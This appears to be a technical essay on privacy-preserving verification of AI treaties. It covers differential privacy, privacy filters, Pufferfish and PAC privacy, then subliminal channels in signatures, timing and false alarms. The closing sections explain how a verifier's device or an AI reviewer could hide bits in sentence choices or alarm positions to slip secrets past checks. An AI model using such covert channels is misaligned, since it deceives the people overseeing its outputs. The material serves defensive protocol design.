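For one permitted alarm, the standard accuracy bound is 8 × (ln k + ln(2/β)) / ε, where k is the number of questions and β is the chance of any error. With 1,000 questions, β = 5 per cent and ε = 1, the bound is about 85 records. Lyu and colleagues reduce the noise for questions where adding a record can only raise the counts, as in this example. They also divide the budget better between the limit and the counts when there are several alarms.

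The figures in this table are illustrative and assume 1,000 threshold questions, a total ε of 1 and a 95 per cent chance that every count outside the margin gets the right answer. The two rows that involve δ use δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Margin in records |
|---|---|
| Laplace noise on every count, basic composition | 9,900 |
| Laplace noise on every count, advanced composition | 1,700 |
| Normally distributed noise on every count, exact accounting | 540 |
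| Sparse vector, one alarm, standard bound | 85 |
| Sparse vector, one alarm, Lyu and colleagues' version | 29 |
| Sparse vector, ten alarms, Lyu and colleagues' version | 150 |

The savings, like the earlier bound for transcripts with few exceptions, arise because an answer that everyone expects reveals little. They also depend on the lab staying well below the limit. A lab whose counts are just below it will set off false alarms, and once these reach the permitted number, the verifier gets no more answers.

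### Published versions that did not work

Lyu and colleagues compared six versions of the technique, their own and five that other researchers had published. Only their own and the one in Dwork and Roth's 2014 textbook were as private as claimed. The other four were less private than claimed, even though they had come with proofs or derivations.

One version published the noisy count after an alarm. Since that count must lie above the secret noisy limit, it reveals information about the limit, and the passes then leak more. A second used too little noise for the number of alarms it allowed. Its inventors applied it with between 50 and 400 alarms, at which the true privacy loss could be about 38 to 300 times the claimed ε. Two others never stopped, however many alarms they raised, and one of those also added no noise to the counts.

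The version without noise on the counts can fail badly, as a small example shows. Let the limit be 0. One archive gives the counts 0 and 1 for two questions, and its neighbour gives 1 and 0. Suppose the answers are "below" and then "above". The first archive produces these answers whenever the noisy limit falls between 0 and 1. The second could produce them only if the noisy limit were both more than 1 and at most 0, which is impossible. So the verifier can learn for certain from two answers which archive it is questioning.

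Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, had already argued that three of these versions gave no finite guarantee. Lyu and colleagues found a mistake in that proof when they noticed that the same reasoning would imply that the correct version gave no finite guarantee either. Experts had therefore made mistakes in both the original proofs and part of the correction.

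Software can catch some of these errors. *Testing Differential Privacy with Dual Interpreters* (2020) presents DPCheck, an automated tester that accepted the two correct versions and rejected the four faulty ones. Hostile governments should insist on such tests and on independent proofs, because such a flaw helps the verifier without leaving a trace in the answers.

### When the verifier sets the price of each answer

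A verifier may want one question answered precisely and others only roughly. It would then set the leakage limit for each answer as it goes, based on what it has learned. The advanced composition theorem allows adaptive questions but assumes that both sides fix the limits in advance, and it can fail if the verifier chooses them along the way.

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for this situation. A privacy filter stops the questioning before the prover's total privacy loss exceeds a budget set at the start. An odometer keeps a running upper bound on the loss so far, without a preset budget. A filter is the better fit for a treaty with a fixed limit.

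Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, built a filter that is as generous as advanced composition. If each answer n has price ε_n, the filter checks before each answer that

√(2·ln(1/δ)·Σε_n²) + ½·Σε_n² ≤ ε

where the sums include the answer about to go out. They found that the quantity to watch is the sum of the squared prices, while the number of answers matters only through that sum.

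With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the squares of the leakage limits on individual answers can add up to about 0.035. That allows 1,000 answers with a limit of about 0.0059 each. One less noisy answer, with a limit of 0.1, uses as much of the budget as 286 of those, and three leave room for only about 140 of them. The verifier can make these trades at any point without weakening the guarantee.

Some modern methods account for leakage more tightly by tracking the full probability distribution of each answer's privacy loss. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, proved that stopping when the combined distribution reaches the budget can still let an adaptive questioner exceed it, except for narrow families of questions. The verifier can look at the early answers and then pick whichever next question does most harm given those answers. For the usual (ε, δ) budget,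 they showed that the overshoot is mild, growing only with powers of the logarithms of 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of rounds. Accounting for normally distributed noise by its single strength parameter remains safe, and their improved filter for it allows about 57 per cent more questions in the average case than the simple one. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) addresses the same problem and extends a central limit theorem, an approximation for long series of answers, to adaptive questioning.

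A treaty could instead use Whitehouse and colleagues' filter and accept somewhat less accurate answers. In the example of 1,000 answers, the filter needs about a quarter more noise than the exact theorem would.

The decision to stop answering can also leak information, much as refusals do in query auditing. An ordinary filter decides when to stop using only the privacy-loss bounds set for each answer. Both sides know these bounds, so the verifier could predict the stop and learns nothing from it. *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) uses the budget more sparingly by counting the privacy actually lost through the answers given. Those losses depend on the records, so a stop reveals something about the records. The paper's filter counts this leakage too and still meets an (ε, δ) guarantee.

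Several governments may question a lab at once, each basing its questions on what the others have just heard. Regehr and colleagues cite proofs that, for all the common forms of differential privacy, such interleaved questioning weakens the privacy guarantee no more than asking the same questions in sequence. A prover can therefore give a coalition a single budget and let its members ask in any order. If it instead gave each of three allies a separate budget of ε = 1, basic composition would put the total at ε = 3 once they pooled their answers.

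### Counting over an archive that keeps growing

A verifier may want a running total, such as the number of logs so far about training across scattered sites. A log filed in the first week is part of every later total, so each new total leaks more about that log. Suppose the verifier gets a daily total for 4,096 days, a little over eleven years, with ε = 1 for the whole period. If the prover adds fresh noise to each total and uses basic composition, each total will typically be off by about 5,800.

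Adding noise once to each day's count of new logs and then summing the noisy counts works much better. Each log affects only one daily count, so every count can use the full ε. The errors accumulate slowly because they partly cancel, and the final total will typically be off by about 90.

Around 2010, two teams, one of which included Dwork, went further and founded the study of continual observation, or private reporting on data that keep arriving. Their method adds noise to subtotals over blocks of 1 day, 2 days, 4 days and so on up to 4,096. Each log falls into 13 blocks, so the noise on each subtotal must be 13 times as large. But the prover can compute any running total by adding at most 12 subtotals, which keeps the total's typical error to at most about 64, and the method's advantage grows with time.

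These figures are for protecting a single log. A project that files logs every week for a year would need user-level privacy, a stronger protection that treats all of one person's entries as one unit.

If the archive is growing, the verifier's questions can also affect the records it later asks about, since a lab may drop a project after a failed query. Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan (2024) proved in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* that the standard composition rules hold even when a questioner mixes questions and changes to the data in any order, across several systems at once.

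Suppose the prover keeps a separate noisy counter for each project, and every log feeds only one counter. If δ is zero, any number of counters together use no more of the leakage budget than one would. This rule fails if δ is positive and the verifier can influence what the lab files, unless the treaty also caps the sum of the δs.

Henzinger and colleagues give a simple example of why adaptive questions are dangerous when δ is above zero. A system's first output includes a random number between 1 and 1/δ, and if the next question is that number, the system publishes everything. A questioner who wrote all the questions beforehand would guess the number only with probability δ, but an adaptive one can read it in the first output and send it back.

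### Would a treaty accept answers that may be false?

Like the beacon defences, noise would produce some false answers that clear violators or accuse innocent labs. Even social scientists, who had much less at stake, questioned whether census data would still be useful when the United States Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, which deliberately adds noise. Governments that already suspect each other of cheating may see noise as official permission to lie.

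Wide margins partly resolve this objection, because both sides know the distribution of the noise and can decide who bears the errors. Suppose that, for the 1,000 counts, the treaty's program adds a margin of 1,700 to every noisy count before comparing it with the limit. There is then a 95 per cent chance that no violation passes anywhere in the series, even one of a single record. A lab has to keep its counts about 3,400 below the limit to be confident of passing, which is less than 0.1 per cent of a limit of 5 million documents.

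This approach doesn't work for outright bans, where the limit is zero. Differential privacy hides whether any one record exists, so it must also hide a single forbidden one. Suppose a check with ε = 1 raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean archives. By definition, it can raise an alarm on at most 2.7 per cent of archives that differ from a clean one by a single banned run, however it is designed. Vadhan warns that differential privacy won't work for analyses meant to act on a particular individual, such as finding a potential terrorist. Most of the treaty queries proposed so far concern one model or one run. Of the six in the earlier table, only the one about the mix of training data is naturally a count over a very large number of records.

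Exact follow-up helps with false accusations. The noisy answers would serve only as a screen, and an alarm would lead to an exact check inside the auditing environment, so an innocent lab would be under suspicion only until that check was done. The privacy budget does not cover the results of these checks, so the treaty would have to cap their number. Otherwise a verifier could use alarms to get exact answers, by setting limits right where it expects the lab's true counts to be. Follow-up does not help with false passes, because they raise no alarm.

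The prover could also cheat with the noise. Bell, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certifying Private Probabilistic Mechanisms* that a company could avoid scrutiny by adding too much noise in the name of privacy. They mention Meta, which must report statistics about its advertising to outside auditors after settling a discrimination lawsuit. A lab that had just exceeded a limit could likewise claim that a low noisy count was due to chance.

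Bell and colleagues built a protocol that rules this out. The prover first commits to its records using a scheme that lets anyone combine the commitments to two numbers into a commitment to their sum. The prover and the verifier then toss coins together in a way that lets only the prover learn how each coin fell but lets the verifier be sure that it was fair. The noise is the number of heads minus the average number expected. To answer a question, the two sides combine the commitments to the relevant records with those to the coins, and the prover reveals only the total. The verifier can confirm that the total is right without seeing the true count or the noise.

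The chance of catching a prover that departs from the agreed distribution equals the size of the departure. In a test on 7,000 census records, the prover needed 1.6 milliseconds to answer a question and the verifier needed 38 microseconds to check it. Computing time would therefore not be an obstacle for thousands of questions.

In principle, one failed proof shows that the prover cheated, but computers occasionally make mistakes. Bell and colleagues calculate how much privacy the prover loses if the parties tolerate a few failures. A treaty body could use that calculation to decide how many failures to allow before it stops the questioning and treats the prover as in breach.

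The protocol certifies the noise and the addition, but like any commitment, it can't show that the records are true. The plain hashes in Cankaya's design would not be enough for this protocol, because hashes can't be added together. Each census record in the test was only 37 bits long and covered age, sex, income and education. A research notebook would first have to be reduced to a short row of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it describes distributed training, and the verifier would have to trust the person or program that filled in the row.

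## Does a budget that protects single records also protect a research direction?

With ε = 1 per record, noisy answers hide whether any one experiment log exists. A research direction shows up in many logs, so the same noise protects it far less.

### Two hundred logs

Suppose a lab has pursued one direction in 200 logs. An archive without the project differs from the real one by 200 records. We can get from one to the other by removing a log at a time, and each removal changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. After k removals, the limit is

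P(M(x) ∈ O) ≤ e^(kε) · P(M(x″) ∈ O)

where x and x″ differ by k records. This rule is called group privacy. With ε = 1 per record, the project's ε is 200, and e²⁰⁰ is a number with 87 digits, so the bound rules out practically nothing. (With a positive δ, the failure probability grows too, and faster than k.)

The privacy loss of 200 is an upper bound, and the actual loss depends on the question. If only three of the project's logs mention a certain chip, the loss from a noisy count of those logs is at most 3. But if all 200 logs are about latent reasoning and the verifier asks how many are, the loss is the full 200. The noise has a scale of 1, so it has practically no chance of making 200 logs look like none.

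To restore ε = 1 for the whole project, the prover has to multiply the noise by 200. A single count is then off by more than 600 about 5 per cent of the time, and the margin that the sparse vector technique needs for a thousand questions grows from about 29 records to about 5,800. Errors this large make the answers useless for an archive of 10,000 logs.

Against a limit of 5 million training documents, 5,800 is still only about 0.1 per cent. But the secret there may be a data source rather than a project. If one licensed collection supplies 2 million of the documents, hiding it takes noise with a scale of 2 million, and the check on the 5 million limit also fails. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) makes the general point that group privacy is meaningful only when the group is small compared with the data set.

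### Choosing what to protect

A prover can change the protected unit by changing what it counts. If the question is how many projects use technique T, one project changes the answer by one, and noise with a scale of 1 is enough to hide that change. But the noise shifts the count by more than 3 about 5 per cent of the time, which is a large error if the lab has only a dozen projects.

The verifier could also count logs but include at most ten from each project, which cuts the noise from 200 to 10. A violator could then run 200 forbidden experiments in one project, and the count would include only ten of them.

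The treaty would have to define where one project ends and the next begins. A lab that files one research direction under 20 project names gets a privacy guarantee up to 20 times weaker for that direction. If it files everything under one name, the count of projects is useless to the verifier. But an inspector who could check the filings against the treaty's definition would see much of what the noise is meant to hide.

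A budget can also protect something smaller than a record. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, test systems that protect only one field of each record, such as whether a user clicked on an advertisement, and treat the rest as public. A lab might protect the "technique" field of a log but reveal its date and the hardware used. Kalemaj and colleagues warn that an attacker can use correlations between public and protected fields. For example, a log that lists four sites and thousands of chips suggests distributed training, whatever the technique field contains.

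Some research directions affect nearly every log in the archive. To protect such a direction, differential privacy must treat the whole archive as the protected unit, which requires the answers to be almost equally likely for any two archives. A verifier can't use those answers to check compliance.

### Why no answer is safe against every belief

Two impossibility results explain why this limit applies to a larger unit. Machanavajjhala's 2012 lecture, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, covers both. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor's result concerns the attacker's background knowledge, and the result Daniel Kifer and Machanavajjhala published in 2011 concerns assumptions about the data.

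Dwork and Naor's argument applies to any useful answer. Suppose a spy reports that the share of a lab's experiments devoted to latent reasoning is twice the industry average. A verifier that doesn't know the average learns little from this. Once the treaty body publishes the average, the verifier can work out the lab's share, even if the lab's records weren't used to calculate the average. More generally, an answer that the verifier couldn't predict can act as the key to a coded message it already holds.

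Kifer and Machanavajjhala's result holds even without a spy. Suppose a lab has a secret, such as whether it is working on direction A or direction B, and a system's answers can distinguish some A archive from some B archive. A verifier that believes the real archive is one of those two, with equal probability, learns the direction from the answer. To be private whatever the verifier believes beforehand, a system must never distinguish an A archive from a B archive, so its answers can't depend on the records in any useful way.

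A compliance answer gives information about the whole archive. "No record here involves the banned method" is useful because it distinguishes some archives from others, so there is always some prior belief that would let a verifier infer something else from it. A prover that wants to give useful answers has to decide which of these beliefs are realistic and protect against them.

Differential privacy avoids the impossibility results by limiting only what one record adds. It therefore hides a fact from the verifier only if other records don't also reveal it. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an infectious disease. If you delete one patient's record from a medical database, the records of the patient's infected relatives still suggest that the patient infected them. Similarly, if a lab deletes the log of its first experiment with a technique,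 the logs of 199 follow-up experiments are still evidence of the technique.

### Naming the secret

Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed an alternative in 2012, which they called Pufferfish. The prover writes down the secrets it wants to hide, the pairs of secrets that the verifier must not be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of beliefs that the verifier might hold about the data. A procedure M meets the definition if, for every such pair (s₁, s₂), every belief θ in Θ and every output ω,

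P(M(X) = ω | s₁, θ) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X) = ω | s₂, θ)

X is the archive, which the verifier treats as random. The inequality limits how far an output can shift the odds between the two secrets. With ε = 1, a verifier that starts with even odds on A and B ends with odds of at most 2.7 to 1.

Attribute privacy, a framework from Zhang and colleagues, protects properties of a whole data set. Dataset attribute privacy hides a fact about the records that exist, such as the share of a hospital's patients with a disease. Distributional attribute privacy hides a property of the distribution the records were drawn from, such as which population a company targets, because this may reveal its marketing strategy. A lab would probably want distributional attribute privacy for its research direction and dataset attribute privacy for the number of experiments it has run on a method.

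Zhang and colleagues give an example with four people and two yes-or-no attributes. The owner publishes how many people have the first attribute and wants to hide how many have the second. Group privacy requires noise of scale 4/ε, because all four people's values might change. If the owner can assume that the chance of having the first attribute is between 40 and 60 per cent, whether or not a person has the second, a scale of 1/ε is enough. The scale rises to 2/ε for a range of 30 to 70 per cent, and to 4/ε with no assumption, the same as under group privacy.

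Some questions need no noise. In another of their examples, a school wants to hide the distribution of its pupils' family income. Their model assumes that income is linked to height only through gender. If that link is weak enough, the school can publish the exact number of tall pupils, but it has to add noise to the number of tall pupils with high test scores, because scores are closely linked to income. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025), a paper on advertising metrics, similarly points out that the share of parents in an audience affects responses to an advertisement about toddlers much more than responses to one about the food in a meal kit. A prover could likewise add noise only to the answers to compliance queries that are closely linked to its secrets.

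These savings depend on assumptions that suit a school's records better than a lab's. Zhang and colleagues assume that records are independent of one another, but researchers choose each experiment based on the last. The distributional version also requires the owner to know how every attribute relates to the others. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) requires this knowledge only for the sensitive properties. A lab would still have to know how closely a verifier could link the lab's secret to everything else in the archive.

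### When zero plus zero is everything

A worse problem with Pufferfish is that the total privacy loss from several queries can exceed the sum of the losses from each. Bai and colleagues describe a procedure that leaks nothing about any single secret when run once but usually reveals the whole database within a few runs.

Suppose a lab has three projects, each equally likely to use latent reasoning or not, independently of the others. The procedure tosses a coin. On heads, it reports whether the second project matches the first and whether the third matches the first. On tails, it reports whether the number of projects using latent reasoning is odd or even. Neither report changes the 50 per cent chance for any one project, so by the definition the loss is zero. But if one run reports that all three projects match and a later run reports an odd number, all three must use latent reasoning. It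 takes three runs on average to get both kinds of report.

Adding more beliefs to Θ does not necessarily help. Bai and colleagues built another example with many beliefs clustered around a realistic guess, which is how a careful prover would choose them. There too, the verifier learns the secret after three runs on average.

They then worked out what would prevent this. If the losses of several procedures are to add up, and if processing an output further must not weaken the guarantee, then the extra constraints have to take the form of differential privacy. Each constraint compares an archive in which one secret is true with an archive in which the other is true. So a prover that wants a running budget for a named secret should start with differentially private answers and convert the loss:

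ε for the secret = b × ε per entry + a(b)

Here b is the number of entries most closely tied to the secret. The penalty a(b) is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the secret can change the probability of everything else in the archive. The first term applies to every answer, but the penalty applies only once.

Suppose the secret strongly affects 20 of the project's 200 logs, and a(20) is 0.5. To keep ε at 1 for the secret, the prover can allow an ε of 0.025 per log, so a count needs noise with a scale of 40. Group privacy would have required a scale of 200.

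However, the penalty covers all the remaining logs together, so small differences in likelihood add up. If the other 180 logs are independent and each is 1 per cent likelier under one direction than under the other, the penalty is 1.8, which is more than the entire budget. To keep it at 0.5, each log's likelihood could differ by only about 0.3 per cent, and I doubt that a lab could show this about its own notebooks. If the lab sets the penalty at 0.5 when the true value is 2, the guarantee can weaken from 1 to 2.5, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of 12 instead of 2.7.

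### Limiting the verifier's guess

PAC privacy (the letters stand for "probably approximately correct") starts from the verifier's chance of guessing right. The secret S comes from a known distribution. An attacker with unlimited computing power knows that distribution and the procedure, sees the output, and makes a guess. The definition limits the probability that the guess succeeds. If the best guess without the output succeeds with probability p₀, and with it p, then

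p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(S; M(S))

so a limit on mutual information, here in natural units, is also a limit on success. For a secret that starts at 50 per cent, a budget of ¼ keeps the attacker's success below 84 per cent, and a budget of 1/1,024 keeps it below 52.2 per cent.

The prover can meet a budget B for one numerical answer by adding normally distributed noise with variance V/(2B), where V is the variance of the true answer across possible secrets. If the true answer is the same for every possible secret, V is zero and the prover doesn't need to add noise.

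Until recently, these budgets could be added together only when the verifier fixed its questions beforehand, because the prover set all the noise using the verifier's initial belief. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas solved this problem in *PAC-Private Responses with Adversarial Composition* (2026). In their method, the prover's program tracks the verifier's belief, as Mardziel and colleagues' system does, and sets the noise in each answer to suit the current belief. The paper proves that the total mutual information is at most the sum of the budgets for the individual answers, even against a hostile verifier.

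The table gives their limits on the attacker's success after 1,000 answers, starting from 50 per cent.

| Budget per answer | Attacker's success after 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| 2⁻¹² | 83.4% |
| 2⁻¹⁶ | 58.7% |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 52.2% |

In a test on a standard set of images, Zhu and colleagues set a budget of 2⁻³² per answer. Their system classified 87.79 per cent of images correctly, and after a million answers an attacker could tell whether a given image was in the training data at most 51.08 per cent of the time. The answers needed little noise because models trained on slightly different data usually give the same classification.

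A yes-or-no answer that depends directly on a 50–50 secret is very different. Written as 1 or 0, it has a variance of ¼, and with a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ per answer, the noise has a standard deviation of about 90.

The prover has to assume that it knows the verifier's starting distribution and that the verifier has no other source of information about the secret, so that the verifier's questions depend on the secret only through earlier answers. A former employee who talks to the verifier breaks the second assumption. The program also has to work out what the answer would have been under every other possible secret. Zhu and colleagues limited the list to 128 possible training sets and trained a model on each. A lab that wanted to hide its research direction would have to invent plausible archives for the directions it didn't take, and the noise would be too small if the invented archives resembled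 the real one too closely.

### One banned architecture and two permitted ones

Suppose a treaty permits architectures A and B and bans C. A lab must answer truthfully whether its model uses C, but it wants to hide which permitted architecture it uses. The verifier gives A and B a 45 per cent chance each and C a 10 per cent chance. (These figures, and the calculations below, are illustrative.)

Let N be the true answer to the treaty question, and let T be the whole transcript, including N. By the chain rule for mutual information,

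I(S;T) = I(S;N) + I(S;T | N)

The first term is the leakage that the treaty requires. Here it is 0.47 bits, the binary entropy of a 10 per cent chance. The second term is the excess, or what the verifier learns beyond the answer it was entitled to. The table shows how the excess grows. A "clue" is a question, such as one about memory use, whose answer is yes 80 per cent of the time for A and 20 per cent for B. The clues are independent once the architecture is known.

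| Answers released | Required leakage (bits) | Excess (bits) | Chance of naming the permitted architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it C? | 0.47 | 0 | 50% |
| Is it C? Plus one clue | 0.47 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Is it C? Plus three clues | 0.47 | 0.53 | 90% |
| Is it C? Is it A? | 0.47 | 0.90 | 100% |

In this case, differential privacy for single records obscures the answer about C, which the verifier should learn, but lets large counts reveal whether the lab uses A or B, which should stay secret.

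With Pufferfish, the prover names the pair "A is in use" and "B is in use" and leaves out every pair that involves C. The treaty question has the same answer for every archive with A or B, as in the earlier case of two designs that no permitted question can separate. Giving the exact answer, even repeatedly, therefore uses none of the privacy budget for that pair. Attribute privacy gives the same result if the lab names the share of its logs that use A as its secret. Under PAC privacy, the prover's program would treat A and B as the possible secrets of a compliant lab, find no variance in the answer, and add no noise. The clues do vary between A and B, so all three methods would add noise to them, and the verifier would learn less from each clue.

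The leakage that the treaty requires can be larger than the table suggests. Suppose the verifier thinks that 2 per cent of labs whose main model uses A also have a side project on C, compared with 30 per cent of labs that use B. If the lab truthfully answers that it has no work on C, the chance that it uses A rises from 50 to 58 per cent. If it admits to such work, the chance that it uses B rises to 94 per cent. Noise could prevent this only by making the answer about C unreliable. The admission alone has a loss of ln 15, or about 2.7, so a truthful check cannot satisfy a lab that demands ε = 1 for the pair A and B. The negotiators could reduce the required leakage only by changing the treaty's requirements. A longer list of permitted architectures would help, because a pass on a list of 16 equally likely designs leaves four bits of uncertainty, while a pass on a list of two leaves one.

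The prover can often remove the excess information without adding noise. The auditing environment can examine memory use, parameter counts and anything else needed to recognise C, and release only the verdict to the verifier.

This works only if the verdict is accurate. Suppose the screening software mistakes B for C once in 1,000 checks and never mistakes A for C. A lab that uses B then has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 checks. If a closer examination clears the lab, the verifier learns that the architecture is B. To prevent this, the environment should finish the closer examination before it releases anything, so that a false alarm and an ordinary pass look the same from outside.

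## Could a verifier smuggle extra information through permitted answers?

Most of the limits on leakage so far assume that the machines computing the answers are honest. In Cankaya's design, one of the machines in the auditing environment belongs to the verifier and reads the prover's plaintext. A hostile verifier could program it to encode what it reads in its answers. A closed list of permitted questions would not prevent this. For example, if the machine reports a failure on a routine training data check whenever it finds architecture A, the verifier learns about the architecture from a question about training data.

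### Counting missiles without finding them

American officials faced this problem in nuclear arms control. In 1978, the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them, according to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998). Simmons was a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

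*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, describes a plan to use giant trucks to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos. Observers would not be able to tell whether a truck was loaded, so an attacker would have to destroy all the silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign this one-bit answer, and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station.

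The Soviet Union had to be able to verify the signatures on the sensors' answers, and the United States had to be unable to forge them. The Americans therefore couldn't hold the signing key, so they couldn't recompute a signature to check that it was the one an honest sensor would send. Simmons discovered that such signatures can carry hidden messages, which he called a subliminal channel. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one of 1,024 silos. If each sensor had hidden its silo number in its signature, moving the missiles around would have been pointless.

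Accounts differ on how serious the flaw was. *Nuclear Command and Control* calls it a potentially "disastrous failure" of the protocol. But Simmons writes that the earliest subliminal channels carried only a couple of bits. At two bits per message, a sensor would have needed five messages to send a silo number, so a strict limit on messages might have contained the leak. The National Security Agency reportedly accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. This was never tested, because the United States never used the system. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a later missile treaty used a simpler method that required no foreign device inside a silo. The Russians could name 20 silos, and the Americans would uncap them for Russian satellites to inspect.

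### How a signature hides a message

Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains the simplest version of the trick. The country that hosts the equipment holds a key that decrypts every message, so it can check that each one contains only what it should. Suppose the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text. The sender uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1, and the host sees the correct text either way. The receiver encrypts the text with both keys and sees which result matches the message.

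In this version, every hidden bit makes messages easier to forge, because it uses up a bit that would otherwise prove they are genuine. Digital signatures don't have this drawback. In the ElGamal scheme, one of Simmons's examples, the signer has a secret number u. To sign a message m, it picks a random number r, calculates x = w^r (mod p) from two public numbers, w and p, and finds the y that satisfies

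m = u·x + r·y (mod p − 1)

The signature consists of x and y, and anyone can check it without knowing u or r. A dishonest signer can use a hidden message in place of the random r, and a receiver who knows u can recover it:

r = (m − u·x) / y (mod p − 1)

A digital signature can carry a hidden message and still look ordinary to everyone except the sender and the intended recipient. The hidden message can be as long as the open one. Simmons wrote that by 1998, signatures made with the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits.

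The receiver can read a short hidden message without the signing key. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a signer that tries random numbers until the signature's bits in ten agreed positions match the message. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

The chapter's remedy is a signature scheme that leaves the signer no random choice, such as RSA. This matters for Cankaya's design because the network taps sign the hashes they send to the verifier. The prover can recompute the hashes but not the signatures, which require the verifier's signing key, so a tap could send a message through its choice of signature if a hash had many valid ones. When each hash has only one valid signature, the prover can use the public key to confirm that the tap sent it.

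Free text has the same weakness. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* describes a sender who uses a secret rule to derive one bit from each sentence and rewrites any sentence that gives the wrong bit, as about half do. An AI reviewer could do this while explaining why a check failed, so a 20-sentence explanation could carry 20 bits beyond what it openly says. Cankaya wants the auditing environment's outputs to be very minimal to prevent this.

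### Checking the output and sending it again

Cankaya's main defence is to compare outputs, both in the auditing environment and at the network tap, where a fibre splitter gives the prover its copy of the hashes. The prover doesn't need to understand how the verifier's machine works inside if it can predict every bit the machine should send.

The light in the fibre could still carry extra information. For example, a device could slightly vary its laser's wavelength in a way that the prover's receiver ignores. To prevent this, the prover's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and sends it on as fresh light, which removes any such variation. The verifier may suspect the prover of altering the signal during this conversion, so another splitter returns a copy of the fresh signal to the verifier's device for comparison.

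A device could also leak information by choosing when to give a correct answer. If it can pick one of 1,024 delays that the verifier can tell apart, each answer carries ten hidden bits, and 10,000 answers carry about 12.5 kilobytes. Even an honest device would reveal something through timing, since rerunning a larger model takes longer. The prover's equipment therefore forwards results in batches or at random times. Random delays only add noise, and a verifier with many answers can average some of it out. A fixed schedule hides the timing completely as long as the device never misses its slot. The taps also don't attach timestamps, because the last digits could contain a message. Instead, both sides record when the hashes arrive.

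The prover can use the same tricks to hide the results of undeclared work in ordinary network traffic. Some fields in that traffic must be unpredictable, because an attacker who could guess them could hijack a connection. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose that the prover and verifier generate the values of these fields through a joint coin toss, like the one Bell and colleagues use for noise.

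Rewriting messages doesn't always remove hidden information. Anderson describes an American wartime censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, in case the wording was a code. The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Anderson concludes that a censor can block a hidden channel completely if the hidden information can be separated cleanly from the open message, but can sometimes only reduce the channel's capacity. Wavelength and timing can be separated cleanly from a verdict, but a false alarm can't, because the alarm is itself the permitted message. A filter that removed suspicious alarms would also remove genuine ones.

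### When no answer comes out

The verifier's machine can't release a false verdict on its own, because an answer leaves the environment only if the machines' outputs match. But that machine can cause a mismatch at any time, which blocks the answer, and the verifier notices that the answer is missing. Cankaya concludes that each deliberate fault can leak one bit.

He cites a result by Yen and Joye about cryptographic chips, such as those in smart cards. An attacker briefly disturbs a chip while it is using a secret key. Depending on the key, the disturbance either spoils the result or leaves it correct. Even if the chip checks its result and gives no reply when it finds an error, the attacker learns something about the key from whether a reply arrives.

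The parties can't ban all faults, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and screening software can misjudge an unusual record. Cankaya wants them to agree on a fault limit beforehand, which would allow for such accidents, but he leaves open how much leakage from technical failures would be acceptable. He warns that leaking even a single-digit number of bits can matter with these machines, because they work directly on model weights, training data and customer data.

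### What ten false alarms a day could carry

One bit is the right figure for an audit considered alone. Over a series, the verifier also learns which audits went wrong, and a dishonest device can choose which ones do.

Suppose a verifier receives 10,000 answers a day, and its device places ten false alarms among them. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 positions out of 10,000. The base-2 logarithm of this number is about 111, so the positions alone can carry about 111 bits a day, or 11 per false alarm. Over a year, this comes to about 40,500 bits, or 5 kilobytes.

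The earlier limit, found by counting the transcripts that contain few exceptions, still holds because it doesn't depend on why an answer was unusual. With honest machines, the exceptions depend on the records and will rarely carry as much useful information as the limit allows, but a dishonest device can get close to it.

In one simple code, the device divides the day's answers into ten blocks of 1,000 and raises one false alarm in each. The alarm's position within its block gives a number from 0 to 999, so ten alarms send 30 decimal digits. Two alarms are enough to send a model's parameter count to three significant figures, one for the digits and one for the number of zeros. An honest series of threshold questions took ten answers to reach about the same precision.

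Five kilobytes hold about 800 words of plain text, or several times as many after compression. That is enough to describe a model's layers and dimensions, the main steps of its training and the idea behind a new algorithm. Scher remarks that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which suggests that they would be the best things to steal this way.

Encryption keys are also small, so at 111 bits a day a device could leak a 128-bit key in two days. In one version of the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the prover stores the keys to encrypted traffic so that auditors can decrypt it later. If those keys leaked, a verifier that had obtained the encrypted traffic by other means could read all of it. Cankaya's rule that confidential data must not leave the facility even in encrypted form makes sense for this reason.

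Large files would take too long to leak at this rate. The weights of a model with 300 billion one-byte parameters would take about 59 million years, and a megabyte of source code would take almost 200. The device would therefore have to select and summarise what it sends, and an AI reviewer that reads notebooks to check compliance would be well suited to that.

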